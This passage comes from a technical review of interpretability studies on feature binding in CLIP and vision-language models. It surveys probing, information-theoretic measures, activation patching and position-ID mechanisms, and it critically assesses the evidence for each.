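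They then tested the image and text vectors separately. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to recover its attribute from CLIP's vector for the whole scene, and tested it on combinations absent from the training scenes. The probes were 95–99% accurate on image vectors and 99–100% on text vectors. So both kinds of vector seemed to encode which attribute belonged to which object, even though CLIP couldn't use that information to match images with text.

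The stated chance levels of 12% and 25% make these accuracies look more impressive than they are, because they assume a guess among all possible attributes. A probe that could detect both colours in a scene, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to register every attribute without linking it to an object, and probes still reached 66% accuracy on these encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. Uselis and colleagues probed networks with random, untrained weights and could identify the objects from image vectors with 71% accuracy, compared with 96% for CLIP. Evidently, a network can preserve some pairing information without having learned to bind anything, so CLIP's lead over these controls is better evidence of learned binding than its lead over chance.

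### Two codes that don't match

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues explain how CLIP can encode pairings and still fail to match them. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors for many scenes containing it. Sums of two object vectors accounted for 75–84% of the variation in image vectors for animal scenes, and 90–92% for text. Subtracting one object's vector from a scene's vector and adding another's also produced a vector very close to that of the edited scene.

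An object vector contains more than information about the object's individual features. Subtracting the average vectors for those features from CLIP's image vectors reduced the accuracy of feature probes from 94% to 5%, but probes still identified the objects with 85% accuracy. Subtracting the object vectors removed both feature and object information.

A simplified calculation shows why this doesn't help with captions. Write the image vector as f + p and the caption vector as g + q, where f and g are sums of feature vectors, and p and q depend on how the features are paired. Swapping the colours in the caption leaves g unchanged but turns q into q′. If the vectors have similar lengths, CLIP's preference for the correct caption is roughly

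(f + p) · (g + q) − (f + p) · (g + q′) = (f + p) · (q − q′).

This is close to zero if the text encoder represents pairings in directions unrelated to those the image encoder uses. CLIP then does little better than chance at choosing between the captions, even though a probe trained only on images can still decode p.

The two encoders' vectors would be more likely to match if each encoder built object vectors from features by a simple rule. To look for such a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the objects' features. On scenes with new combinations of features, the predicted vectors usually contained the right features, but the predicted image vectors gave the right objects at most 20% of the time. This is the evidence for the view, mentioned earlier, that CLIP treats each combination as a special case, which probably keeps its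 image and text vectors from matching.

This last step is an inference, and an earlier result complicates it. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single linear transformation on captions with swapped attributes, and applying it to CLIP's text vectors substantially improved caption matching. Such a simple correction shouldn't work if the two codes differed in an entirely irregular way. The findings are compatible if the transformation mainly helps with combinations similar to those in its training captions.

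The models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch did learn to match new combinations. With 125,000 possible objects, the models' performance on unseen objects went from below chance to almost perfect when the share of objects in training rose from 30% to 40%.

CLIP's failure at caption matching is also weak evidence about vision-language models that use its encoder, because these models receive many visual tokens instead of one vector for the whole image.

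### Measuring binding in bits

Probe accuracy mixes two abilities: detecting the features and knowing how they combine. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang and colleagues separate them with information theory. Let O be the list of objects in a scene, F the list of features, and Z the model's representation. Binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, measured in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

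Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain a red square and a blue circle, or a blue square and a red circle, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which pair is present. A plain sum of features is the same for both scenes, so it provides 0 bits. A representation that always distinguishes the scenes provides 1 bit. One that lets a probe choose correctly 90% of the time, equally often for both scenes, provides about 0.53 bits.

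Now add two equally likely scenes in which green and yellow replace red and blue. The uncertainty rises to two bits. The plain sum reveals which two colours are present, so it provides one bit, half the total, without containing anything about pairing. The second measure corrects for this by subtracting the information about features:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

For the plain sum, this gives 1 − 1 = 0.

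Huang and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty from the prediction loss of a trained probe. On average, the loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so a weak probe underestimates the binding information. The second measure is the difference between two such estimates and could be too high or too low.

The main test used eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 possible objects. Each image contained six colours and six shapes, and showed 18 non-overlapping objects out of the 36 these could form. Probes predicted which of the 64 objects were present in test images whose sets of colours and shapes never occurred in training. Of the 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects were present, only 7.0 concerned which features were present. The table shows how much of the uncertainty the probes resolved from the final layer of DINOv2-Large.

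| Tokens | Probe | Binding information | Binding information beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, recovered almost no pairing information from the summary token. But a quadratic probe, which can also multiply those numbers together, recovered a good deal. A negative result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't encoded a pairing.

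The probe also did better than the 48.5% figure suggests. It was right about roughly 90% of the possible objects, compared with 72% for always predicting that an object is absent.

The result for patch tokens has a different limitation. The attention probe learned which tokens to weight, and its largest weight almost always fell on the target object. The objects didn't overlap, so a token on the red square could contain "red" and "square" simply because both are at that location. The language backbone would still have to gather each object's features without mixing them with those of other objects.

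Huang and colleagues also lowered the camera in rendered scenes so that objects hid more of one another. Binding information beyond features fell steadily from 58.7% at the highest camera position to 45.0% at the lowest. In this test, the probes read the summary token and the average of all patch tokens, so some of the loss may come from the averaging. Hiding more of each object also makes its shape harder to recognise.

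In scenes with seven colours and seven shapes, a version of CLIP that takes 336-pixel images retained 56.4% of the binding information beyond features, compared with 47.7% for the 224-pixel version. Some apparent binding failures may therefore begin with a lack of image detail.

### Which patches belong together

An object in a photograph usually covers many patches, so a model has to work out which patches belong together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches came from the same object. The best probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always choosing "different". It reached 82.9% on CLIP but only 76.3% on MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in missing patches, so the signal depends on how the encoder was trained.

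Li and colleagues also removed this signal from the encoder's activations, which made the encoder worse at other tasks. This is evidence that the encoder uses the signal, but it doesn't show that a language backbone uses it to answer questions.

The signal is weakest in some situations where misbinding would be most likely. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that it fades with distance. Probes correctly grouped two patches of the same object 97.5% of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time when it covered 64 or more. They were also 12–13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even at equal distances and sizes. Three cars in a row, as in the InstaBind-Lite photographs, are therefore a hard case for this signal. But Singal tested encoders alone, so we don't know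 whether a weak signal predicts wrong answers.

Singal found no effect of occlusion after accounting for object size. This is a reason to check whether object size explains part of the result with the lowered camera. The two results don't contradict each other, since grouping patches is different from pairing colours with shapes.

### Changing the colour that a model reports

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for directions that represent colours and shapes inside Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They then tested whether changing a vector along these directions changed the answer. To turn colour A into colour B, they edited every visual token h as follows:

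h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B,

where v_A and v_B are vectors of length one for the two colours. If a token has a component of 3 along the direction for red, the edit removes it and adds 3 along the direction for blue. After such an edit, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue.

The directions came from two main methods. One took them from a probe trained to detect the colour or shape. The other averaged the vectors of patches that showed that colour or shape and removed what they shared with patches in general. The averaged directions consistently changed the models' answers more reliably than the probe directions did, so the best direction for detecting a colour isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

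The vectors for combinations such as "red square" had separate components for colour and shape, as expected from a compositional code. Savietto and colleagues also found that, in visual search and colour similarity tasks, models made more errors or were less confident when the vectors for the relevant concepts overlapped more.

This pattern fits the interference theory, but the vectors may be similar only because the colours look similar. Orange and red are easy to confuse even when only one object is present. A better test would compare pairs of colours whose vectors overlap equally, in scenes with one object and with several. The edits to natural photographs show that the model uses the colour direction, but they don't show how it links a colour to one object, because they change red to blue throughout the image.

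### Models that do worse than their encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with what can be read directly from their encoders, on tasks such as judging depth and finding matching points in two images. The models often scored close to chance, while direct readouts of their encoders did far better.

Fu and colleagues considered three explanations. The visual information might degrade on its way through the model, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. The prompts might be unsuitable, but optimising them helped only somewhat. Fine-tuning the language backbone brought the largest gains, and they conclude that the main bottleneck is the backbone's ability to interpret visual representations.

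This is good evidence that a model can answer poorly even when its encoder is good. It is less clear that the models "overlook" information they could otherwise use. Researchers design a direct readout for one task, whereas the model has to understand the question, compare the relevant points and choose an option. Fine-tuning may teach the backbone a comparison it had never learned. None of the tasks mentioned requires the model to track which of several objects has which colour.

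A model might fail to use what it encodes because it compares objects mainly through words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match shapes much better when the shapes have familiar names, even though probes find enough visual information for shapes without familiar names too. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. If models do rely on words this way, they could have trouble comparing two cars because both are called "car", even if the cars' features had not mixed.

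The backbone can also make up for a weak encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, blocked some of the exchange of information between patches in three models built on CLIP, and the backbone largely recovered the lost performance. A probe that finds no pairing in the encoder's output therefore doesn't prove that the model will fail, because the backbone may still work it out.

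### Probing the trials that go wrong

Most of the probe results are averages over all images, so they can't show that a model encodes an image correctly when it describes it wrongly. The model may fail on the same images where the probe fails.

Averages do sometimes set a limit. If a probe is right on a share p of the trials and the model on a smaller share a of the same trials, the probe must be right on at least

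(p − a) / (1 − a)

of the model's errors. With a probe at 95% and a model at 80%, that is 75%. With a probe at 85%, it is only 25%. But this calculation works only when both face the same question on the same images, and it doesn't show that the model could have used what the probe read.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) applied probes directly to errors, but only in text. They assigned values to two labels in a prompt, for example KEY1 = [apple] and later KEY2 = [banana], with filler text after each, and then asked the model for the value of KEY1. Answering "banana" is the text equivalent of a selection error.

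With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 20% of 800 trials. In 64% of its errors, or about 410 trials, it gave another word from the set of possible answers. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last-layer vectors from these trials, and it recovered the correct word 74% of the time. They compare this with 2% and conclude that the model had encoded the answer without using it.

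The 2% is the chance of guessing the right word from about 50 candidates, not the model's own score, which is zero on these trials by definition. Like the 12% in the CLIP experiments, it is a weak baseline, because a probe that could detect which two values the prompt had assigned, but not which label each belonged to, would be right about half the time. The probe clearly does better than such guessing in this setting, but not in the others. With 512 tokens of filler, its accuracy fell to 39%. In a harder task, where one label received three values in turn and the model had to give the first, its accuracy was 35% and 12%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three values.

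Even the 74% doesn't show that the model had bound the value to the right label. The question in the prompt template is always about the first label, so the probe could succeed by learning to read whichever value came first. A better test would vary which label the question is about. It would also train the probe on trials the model got right, then apply it to the errors to see whether the answer was present in its usual form.

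"Encoded but not used" may not be the best description either, because the model computes its next word from the same last-layer vector that the probe reads. In a separate run of the task, the correct word's raw score was on average 1.81 below that of the highest-scoring alternative, which makes it about a sixth as probable. The correct answer may have influenced the output without scoring high enough to be chosen.

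Activation patching supports the idea that the correct and wrong values compete in late layers. In three model families, Karim and colleagues found that attention in these layers tended to restore the correct value, while the components after attention tended to favour the wrong one. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows how much distance matters, but it can't show that the original copy of the answer was still available, because each repetition gives the model a new one.

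Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, also studied language models that fail to give an answer a probe can find. When they raised the internal support for the correct answer to the level typical of successful trials, most of the models chose the correct first token in more than half of the failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so decoding the start of an answer from a model doesn't show that the model can produce the whole answer.

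### Is there an equivalent with images?

The study with the most closely matching design is *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026), which examined errors that LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B made on POPE, an object-presence test. Zhang used the logit lens, which applies each model's own final readout to its middle layers and requires no trained probe. In 68–91% of the errors, the correct answer was the most probable word at one or more of these layers.

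The evidence that the middle layers encode the correct answer is much less convincing when the errors are split by the answer given. When the models wrongly answered "no", the middle layers favoured the correct "yes" in 95–100% of cases. When they wrongly answered "yes", the middle layers favoured the correct "no" in less than 5%. Middle layers that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce almost the same result. For LLaVA, about 74% of the errors were wrong "no" answers, which nearly equals the 74.5% of errors in which the correct answer was supposedly encoded.

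Zhang also reports that patching the middle layers almost never corrected an answer, and concludes that the encoded answer doesn't affect the output. But the replacement vectors came from questions with the opposite correct answer, so when the model should have answered "yes", it received a vector from a question where "no" was correct. That patch would be unlikely to produce a "yes" even if the model normally uses these layers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about presence errors, and it doesn't test pairing.

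The counting experiments described earlier come closer. Probes often recovered the correct number of legs or stripes when the model gave the familiar number instead. El-Shangiti and colleagues found that the directions probes use to read the true count differ substantially from those that encode the model's answer. These are reasonable signs that a model can encode the correct count and still give a different answer. However, counting does not require the model to determine which colour belongs to which object.

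*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examined where a model attends when it misnames the letter in one panel of a picture. The model was right 98% of the time. In 61% of its errors, it gave a letter that appeared nowhere in the picture, such as O for Q. The attention heads that track the panel in question were on the correct panel in 97.6% of these cases, so the model was probably misreading the letter. In another 0.8% of all answers, or about two in five of the errors, it named a letter from a different panel. For misbinding, the important question is where those heads attended in these wrong-panel errors.

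Researchers can also ask the model for each fact directly. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards with prices, weights, colours and lists of compatible items, and asked them to choose a set of cards that met several conditions. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly in 362 of 400 grids, but it chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those grids.

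The models seemed to perceive the cards correctly but answer wrongly, probably because the main difficulty was satisfying all the conditions together. They also failed often when they received the facts as text, and they did far better when they only had to find cards that matched a description. Dai and colleagues point out that a correct answer to a separate question doesn't prove that the model represented the fact while it was choosing.

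Swapping internal states shows more directly than probing what a model uses. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that probes could read simple visual judgments from several layers, but swapping those layers' states between two images affected the answer at only some of them. This supports the distinction between information that is present and information that is used. The swaps used only pairs of images that the model had judged correctly, so they do not show what happens in an error.

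None of these experiments tests whether the correct pairing is present when a model names the wrong object's colour. Researchers could test this with many pictures of two cars in different colours. Using only trials that the model got right, they would train one probe on the visual tokens of the left car and another on the vector at the last text position. They would then apply both probes to trials where the left car is red and the model answers "blue".

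| Probe on the left car's tokens | Probe at the last text position | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | The encoder misrepresented the left car's colour |
| Red | Blue | The backbone fetched the other car's colour |
| Red | Red | The correct colour reached the end but lost to a rival |

Chance accuracy for the second probe would be about 50%, since both colours are in the picture. The questions should ask about the left and right cars equally often, so that the probe can't succeed by always reading the same side. A third probe could help tell a pairing error from a selection error in the second row by checking whether the last position also contains the other car's body shape. Patching would then be needed to confirm that the model uses what the probes read.

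## How models use position to link features to objects

A model that has encoded the colours of both cars still has to retrieve the right colour when it answers. Researchers first studied how language models do this with text alone. They later found a similar mechanism in vision-language models, which seem to use an object's position in the picture to find its features.

### Shared indices in text

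Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts about where people live, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, a model has to keep Bob together with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt found that it does this by marking both members of a pair with the same index, which they call a binding ID. The vectors for the k-th name and the k-th country are roughly

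name vector = f(name) + b(k), country vector = g(country) + c(k),

where f and g represent the content, while b(k) and c(k) mark the pair whatever it contains. When the question is about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

If this is correct, swapping the IDs should produce predictable false answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second ID by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. The accuracy of LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. The model must have placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, because if the change had only damaged it, it would have guessed and been right about half the time. Swapping the names' IDs had the same effect, and swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Adding random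 vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Shifting the words' positions in the sequence had little effect, so the IDs don't simply record where a word stands in the text. IDs can be more or less alike, and when Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly the same ID, accuracy dropped to about 50%. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

### Several ways to find the same item

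Most of those tests used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of 20 pairs, written as clauses such as "Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves pie". It found that a model can answer "Who loves pie?" in three ways. The positional method works out that pie is in the second clause and returns the name in that clause. The lexical method returns the name that occurs with "pie", wherever the clause is. In the reflexive method, the model uses a pointer to "Ann" that it set up earlier.

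To tell these methods apart, the researchers patched in vectors from a second prompt, chosen so that each method would produce a different answer. The positional method dominated at the start and end of the list but explained only about 20% of one model's answers in the middle. Many of the answers that none of the methods predicted came from clauses near the position the positional method would have selected, so the index seems to have been imprecise rather than absent.

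A formula combining all three methods matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The 0.44 understates the importance of position because the position-only formula put all its probability on a single clause. Even spreading the probability evenly over the list scored higher (0.50). When Gur-Arieh and colleagues let the position-only formula spread its probability over nearby clauses, it scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. They saw similar mixtures of methods in nine models and tested two of these on ten tasks.

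Training on images may also change how much a model relies on position. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small model on text lists of up to eight coloured shapes. Its average accuracy on longer lists rose from 37% to 70% after further training that included images. Patching showed that the model had switched from mainly positional retrieval to retrieval by content. Released vision-language models had also shifted towards retrieval by content compared with the language models they were built on. These tests measured retrieval from text, where position means order in a list, so the results are compatible with a role for position in pictures, but they give reason to doubt that position alone explains how models link features to objects.

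### One index for patches and words

In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) tested whether shared indices also connect pictures to text. For example, they showed LLaVA-OneVision-7B a picture of a green sphere and a red cube, with a text saying that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I, and asked what the sphere contains. The text never mentions a sphere, so the model has to use the picture to connect "sphere" with "green object".

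Saravanan and colleagues swapped the estimated IDs on the two objects' visual tokens, and accuracy fell from 100% to at most 5%. Swapping the IDs on the words for the objects' contents had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 95%, and random vectors had no effect. An object's visual tokens and the words for its contents therefore seem to share an index.

The experiment covers only one model and two objects, which always appeared in the same two places. The index could therefore represent either the object's place in the picture or its order in the text. The edits also worked best when they included a three-token border around each object, so swapping only the object's patches may not change the answer.

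### Three kinds of attention head

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that vision-language models link features to objects using position IDs, which are internal indices for where an object is, independent of what it looks like.

In their main task, the model completes a description. Suppose a picture shows a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, and the prompt is "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The correct continuation is "green triangle". According to Assouel and colleagues, the model finds it as follows:

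1. At the words "red square", ID retrieval heads match the description to the visual tokens. They copy the matching object's position ID into the text, but not its features. The same happens at "blue circle".
2. At the final "a", ID selection heads use the IDs of the described objects to choose the ID of the object that is left.
3. Feature retrieval heads use the chosen ID as their query. They attend to the patches at that position and copy back the object's colour and shape.

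The model's internal vectors change in this order. In Qwen2-VL, the vectors for the described objects reflected position most strongly in layers 14–17. The vector at the final "a" reflected position most strongly in layers 18–21 and features most strongly in layers 23–26. These results are only correlational, so Assouel and colleagues used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible.

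The researchers used pictures with two objects, such as a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. For that picture, the correct next word after the prompt "a red square and a" is "blue". The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output from a run on a second picture.

| Heads | Second picture | Where the patch goes | Predicted answer | Main layers in Qwen2-VL |
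|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The objects have changed places | The words "red square" | "red" | 12–16 |
| ID selection | The objects have changed places | The final "a" | "red" | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | The circle is green instead of blue | The final "a" | "green" | 20–27 |

In the second picture for the ID retrieval test, the red square is on the right. A head patched from that run therefore marks the right position as the one already described. The model then selects the left position, where the red square is in the first picture, and repeats "red".

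The ID selection test distinguishes whether a head carries an object's position or its feature. The patched head has selected "left" because the blue circle is on the left in the second picture. In the first picture the red square is on the left, so "left" picks out the red square instead. If the head carried the colour itself, it would have output "blue" in both runs, and the patch would have changed nothing.

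The score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the predicted answer:

s = [ℓ′(new) − ℓ′(old)] − [ℓ(new) − ℓ(old)],

where ℓ is a word's logit without the patch, ℓ′ is its logit with the patch, "old" is the original answer and "new" is the predicted one. If "blue" leads "red" by 5 before the patch and "red" leads by 2 afterwards, the score is 2 − (−5) = 7. Assouel and colleagues averaged the score over 50 samples for each test.

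They found the three kinds of head in seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The evidence for individual ID retrieval heads is weaker than for the other two kinds. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the best ID retrieval head scored about 0.16, compared with about 3.5 for the best feature retrieval head. The model may spread this step over many heads, so that patching one has little effect.

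In the Qwen models, the position ID mostly represents an object's place relative to the other objects, such as "top left of the four", rather than its place in the image. This was less clear in the LLaVA models.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports a similar sequence in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, which had to name the letter inside a given shape, such as a star, in a row of panels. The experiments show that the model finds the position using attention queries at the word "star", which encode the requested shape, and the keys of the visual tokens, which encode the layout. Copying only the queries from a run that asked about a heart made the model name the letter inside the heart in its own picture 81% of the time. Copying only the keys from another picture made it name the letter in its own panel at the position where the other picture had the star 83% of the time. The first step therefore uses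 content to find a position, which fits the mixture of methods in text.

### Changing the position changes the answer

If models use position IDs, editing those IDs should make a model pick the wrong object. Assouel and colleagues tested this on 200 photorealistic computer-generated pictures, each with two animals of different colours. For each set of heads, they estimated the average vector for "left" and for "right", then subtracted one and added the other. The edit produced the predicted answer more than 79% of the time for all three kinds of head in all seven models.

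This figure is probably somewhat too favourable. Assouel and colleagues report results for the edit strength and number of heads that worked best. The predicted answer was also the animal named in the prompt, so a model might repeat that animal simply because the edit had disrupted its selection.

In another of their tests, which avoids the problem of repetition, they asked for the colour of a given shape and swapped the position IDs in the attention keys of two objects' patches. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, had already run this test on Qwen2-VL for an earlier version of the paper, with four objects in each picture. When they edited layers 21–28, the model gave the colour of the intended wrong object 93–99% of the time. Disruption alone could hardly make the model choose one particular wrong object out of three so reliably. The edit worked far less well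 in earlier layers.

The experiments with letters give similar evidence, with better controls. Replacing the output of 16 heads at the word "star" changed the model's answer to the letter in a different panel in 86% of held-out cases. Replacing the output of 16 random heads did so in at most 0.1%.

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models had location vectors at the words for objects. In tests on ordinary photographs, changing these vectors reversed the median model's preference between "left" and "right" in about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same size did so in about 30%, so not all of the effect comes from the location information.

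Assouel and colleagues also suggest that models use the same mechanism to count. Disabling the 250 highest-scoring of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 2,560 heads reduced its counting accuracy to zero, while disabling the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. But the lowest-scoring heads may do little in any task, so random heads from the same layers would be a better comparison. The prompt also told the model to list the objects before giving the total, so the heads may be necessary for listing rather than counting.

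### When objects share features

These edits show that a wrong position can cause a wrong answer. To study whether wrong positions also cause the errors that models make without such edits, Assouel and colleagues compared scenes with low and high feature entropy. In a low-entropy 3 × 3 grid, the nine objects covered every combination of three colours and three shapes. In a high-entropy grid, no two objects shared a colour or a shape.

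When entropy was low, models completed the descriptions less accurately, and their vectors reflected the objects' positions less well, both at the words for the described objects and at the final "a". Assouel and colleagues conclude that shared features interfere with ID retrieval and make ID selection more ambiguous.

The attention formula shows how this could happen. Suppose again that each matching feature adds 3 points to an object's score. At the words "red square", an ID retrieval head would put 98% of its weight on the right object in the high-entropy grid. In the low-entropy grid, where four other objects are red or square, that weight falls to 83%. With 16 objects covering four colours and four shapes, it falls to 76%. The head would then copy a blend of several positions. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* reports that attention in a search task went mainly to distractors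 that shared a feature with the target, which offers some support for this explanation.

The weaker position signal at the final "a" could also come from trials in which the model clearly selected the wrong object. Assouel and colleagues compared the model's vectors with the position of the correct object, so these trials would weaken the match even if every position ID was sharp. Repeating the comparison with only the trials the model got right would help distinguish blurred IDs from clear but wrong ones.

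### Patching in a better position

In the June 2025 version of the paper, Assouel, Campbell and Webb used patching on Qwen2-VL-7B to test for a causal link. For each grid position, they averaged the layer-18 vectors at the final "a" over high-entropy trials in which the missing object was at that position. They then inserted this average into low-entropy trials with the same correct position. Accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.94 on 3 × 3 grids and from 0.59 to 0.70 on 4 × 4 grids. These gains are about half the accuracy gap between low- and high-entropy trials.

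Appendix D of the published version has a different test, which replaces only the outputs of the ID selection heads rather than the whole vector at the final "a". It covers four other models. The averages come from successful high-entropy trials.

| Model and test | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy, patched | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3 × 3 (2025) | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
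| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4 × 4 (2025) | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2026) | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2026) | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2026) | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2026) | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Accuracy rose in every model, but of the four in the published version, only Qwen2.5-VL-3B recovered half the gap. Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B gained least because its position IDs were imprecise even in high-entropy scenes. This is plausible, but other faults that the patch doesn't repair would also explain a small gain.

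The published version, which replaces only the outputs of heads chosen for their role in selection, is better evidence about the cause. Replacing the whole vector at a token could help for reasons unrelated to position, because that vector contains everything the model has computed there. However, replacing only the head outputs may repair less, because other heads can still pass on the poor position information.

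Both tests share a weakness with the counting experiment that added a vector pointing to the correct number. The researchers chose each patch according to where the missing object was, so the patch supplied the answer to the selection step. This should help whenever the model's choice of object is uncertain, whatever the cause. The tests therefore show that the model can often retrieve the right features once it has the right position, but not that interference had damaged the position ID.

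### Are binding errors "traced" to this mechanism?

The evidence supports the claim that poor position information contributes to binding errors when models complete descriptions of artificial grids. Assouel and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that binding errors "can be traced directly to failures in these mechanisms".

Between 45% and 89% of the accuracy gap remained after patching. Even with the correct position supplied, Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on 30% of the low-entropy 4 × 4 grids. Some of these errors may arise later, when the model retrieves the features. Others may have remained because the patch was incomplete. The 2025 version found position heads in layers 18–21, so heads after the patched layer could have reintroduced a wrong position.

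The tests on realistic pictures show that models use position IDs to describe animals, but they also don't examine cases where a model misdescribed an animal without any editing. The completion task is unusual. In a 3 × 3 grid, the model has to match eight descriptions to eight objects and work out which object remains. A question about the colour of the car on the left doesn't require this elimination, so errors in that step may be rare in ordinary use.

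It is also unclear why position IDs get worse in low-entropy scenes, as Assouel and colleagues noted in 2025. Attention to similar objects could blur the IDs in the backbone, or the position signal could already be poor when it arrives there. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes most of the ordering information to the vision encoder. The two explanations suggest different repairs, so it is premature to assume that a method such as training models to point at objects would fix the right component.

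### Which failures produce which errors

If the ID selection heads select the wrong position, the feature retrieval heads should all read from that position. In the example, the model would write "blue circle" instead of "green triangle", which is a selection error. A failure in ID retrieval can have the same result. If the model retrieves the triangle's position at the words "blue circle", the triangle seems already described and the circle seems missing.

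A pairing error, such as "green circle", combines features from two places and most likely arises during feature retrieval. If the position ID is a blend of two positions, the heads may read the colour mainly from one object and the shape mainly from the other. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* found that partly different sets of heads read letters, shapes and drawn objects, so heads for different features could read from different objects even when the position is clear. The model also writes "green" before the shape, so it has to find the object again for the next word and may return to a different one.

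A failure in ID retrieval can also produce a pairing error when the model has to state a position. If the word "hatchback" receives the convertible's location, the model may say the hatchback is on the left. Kang and colleagues attribute some of the LLaVA and LLaMA models' wrong answers about object locations to incorrect location vectors of this kind. They blame these vectors on weak vision encoders or poor integration of image and text.

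The low-entropy grids can't show which of the two errors occurred. They contain every combination of their colours and shapes, so any wrong answer built from those features matches an object in the grid. A model that outputs "red circle" may have selected the red circle, or it may have joined red from one object to a circle from another. If a grid left out some combinations, naming a missing one would be a pairing error, and repeating an object from the prompt would usually be a selection error.

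Researchers could also train a probe on correct trials to read the selected position, and apply it at the final "a" in trials where the model made an error. If the probe gave the position of the object the model then named, that would be strong evidence that the model had selected the wrong object. If it gave the correct position, the error would have to come from fetching the features or from a later step.

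## Where the position information comes from

The vision encoder may supply position information with each visual token, or the language backbone may derive it from the order of the tokens. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tried to separate these two sources in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, a revised version of their March 2026 paper *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models*.

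Most of the pictures show three objects in a row or column, such as a red, a green and a blue square. The model completes a sentence like "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The experiments covered five open models, usually with 100 pairs of pictures per condition.

### Order before colour

In the first experiment, the researchers patched the last text position. Suppose a second picture shows a brown, a black and a grey square, and the question asks which colour is to the right of the black one. The researchers copy the vector at the last text position from this run into the first run, one layer at a time.

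When the patch is applied in an early layer, the model still answers "red". In the last layers, the patch makes it answer "grey", because the copied vector already contains the second run's answer. In the middle layers, the patch makes it answer "blue", which is wrong in both runs. There the vector evidently carries something like "the one on the right", and later layers then retrieve the colour at that place in the first picture.

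All five models showed this sequence. The changes occurred in layers 18–21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22–25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This agrees well with Assouel and colleagues' finding that models select a position ID before they retrieve features.

### Position in the background patches

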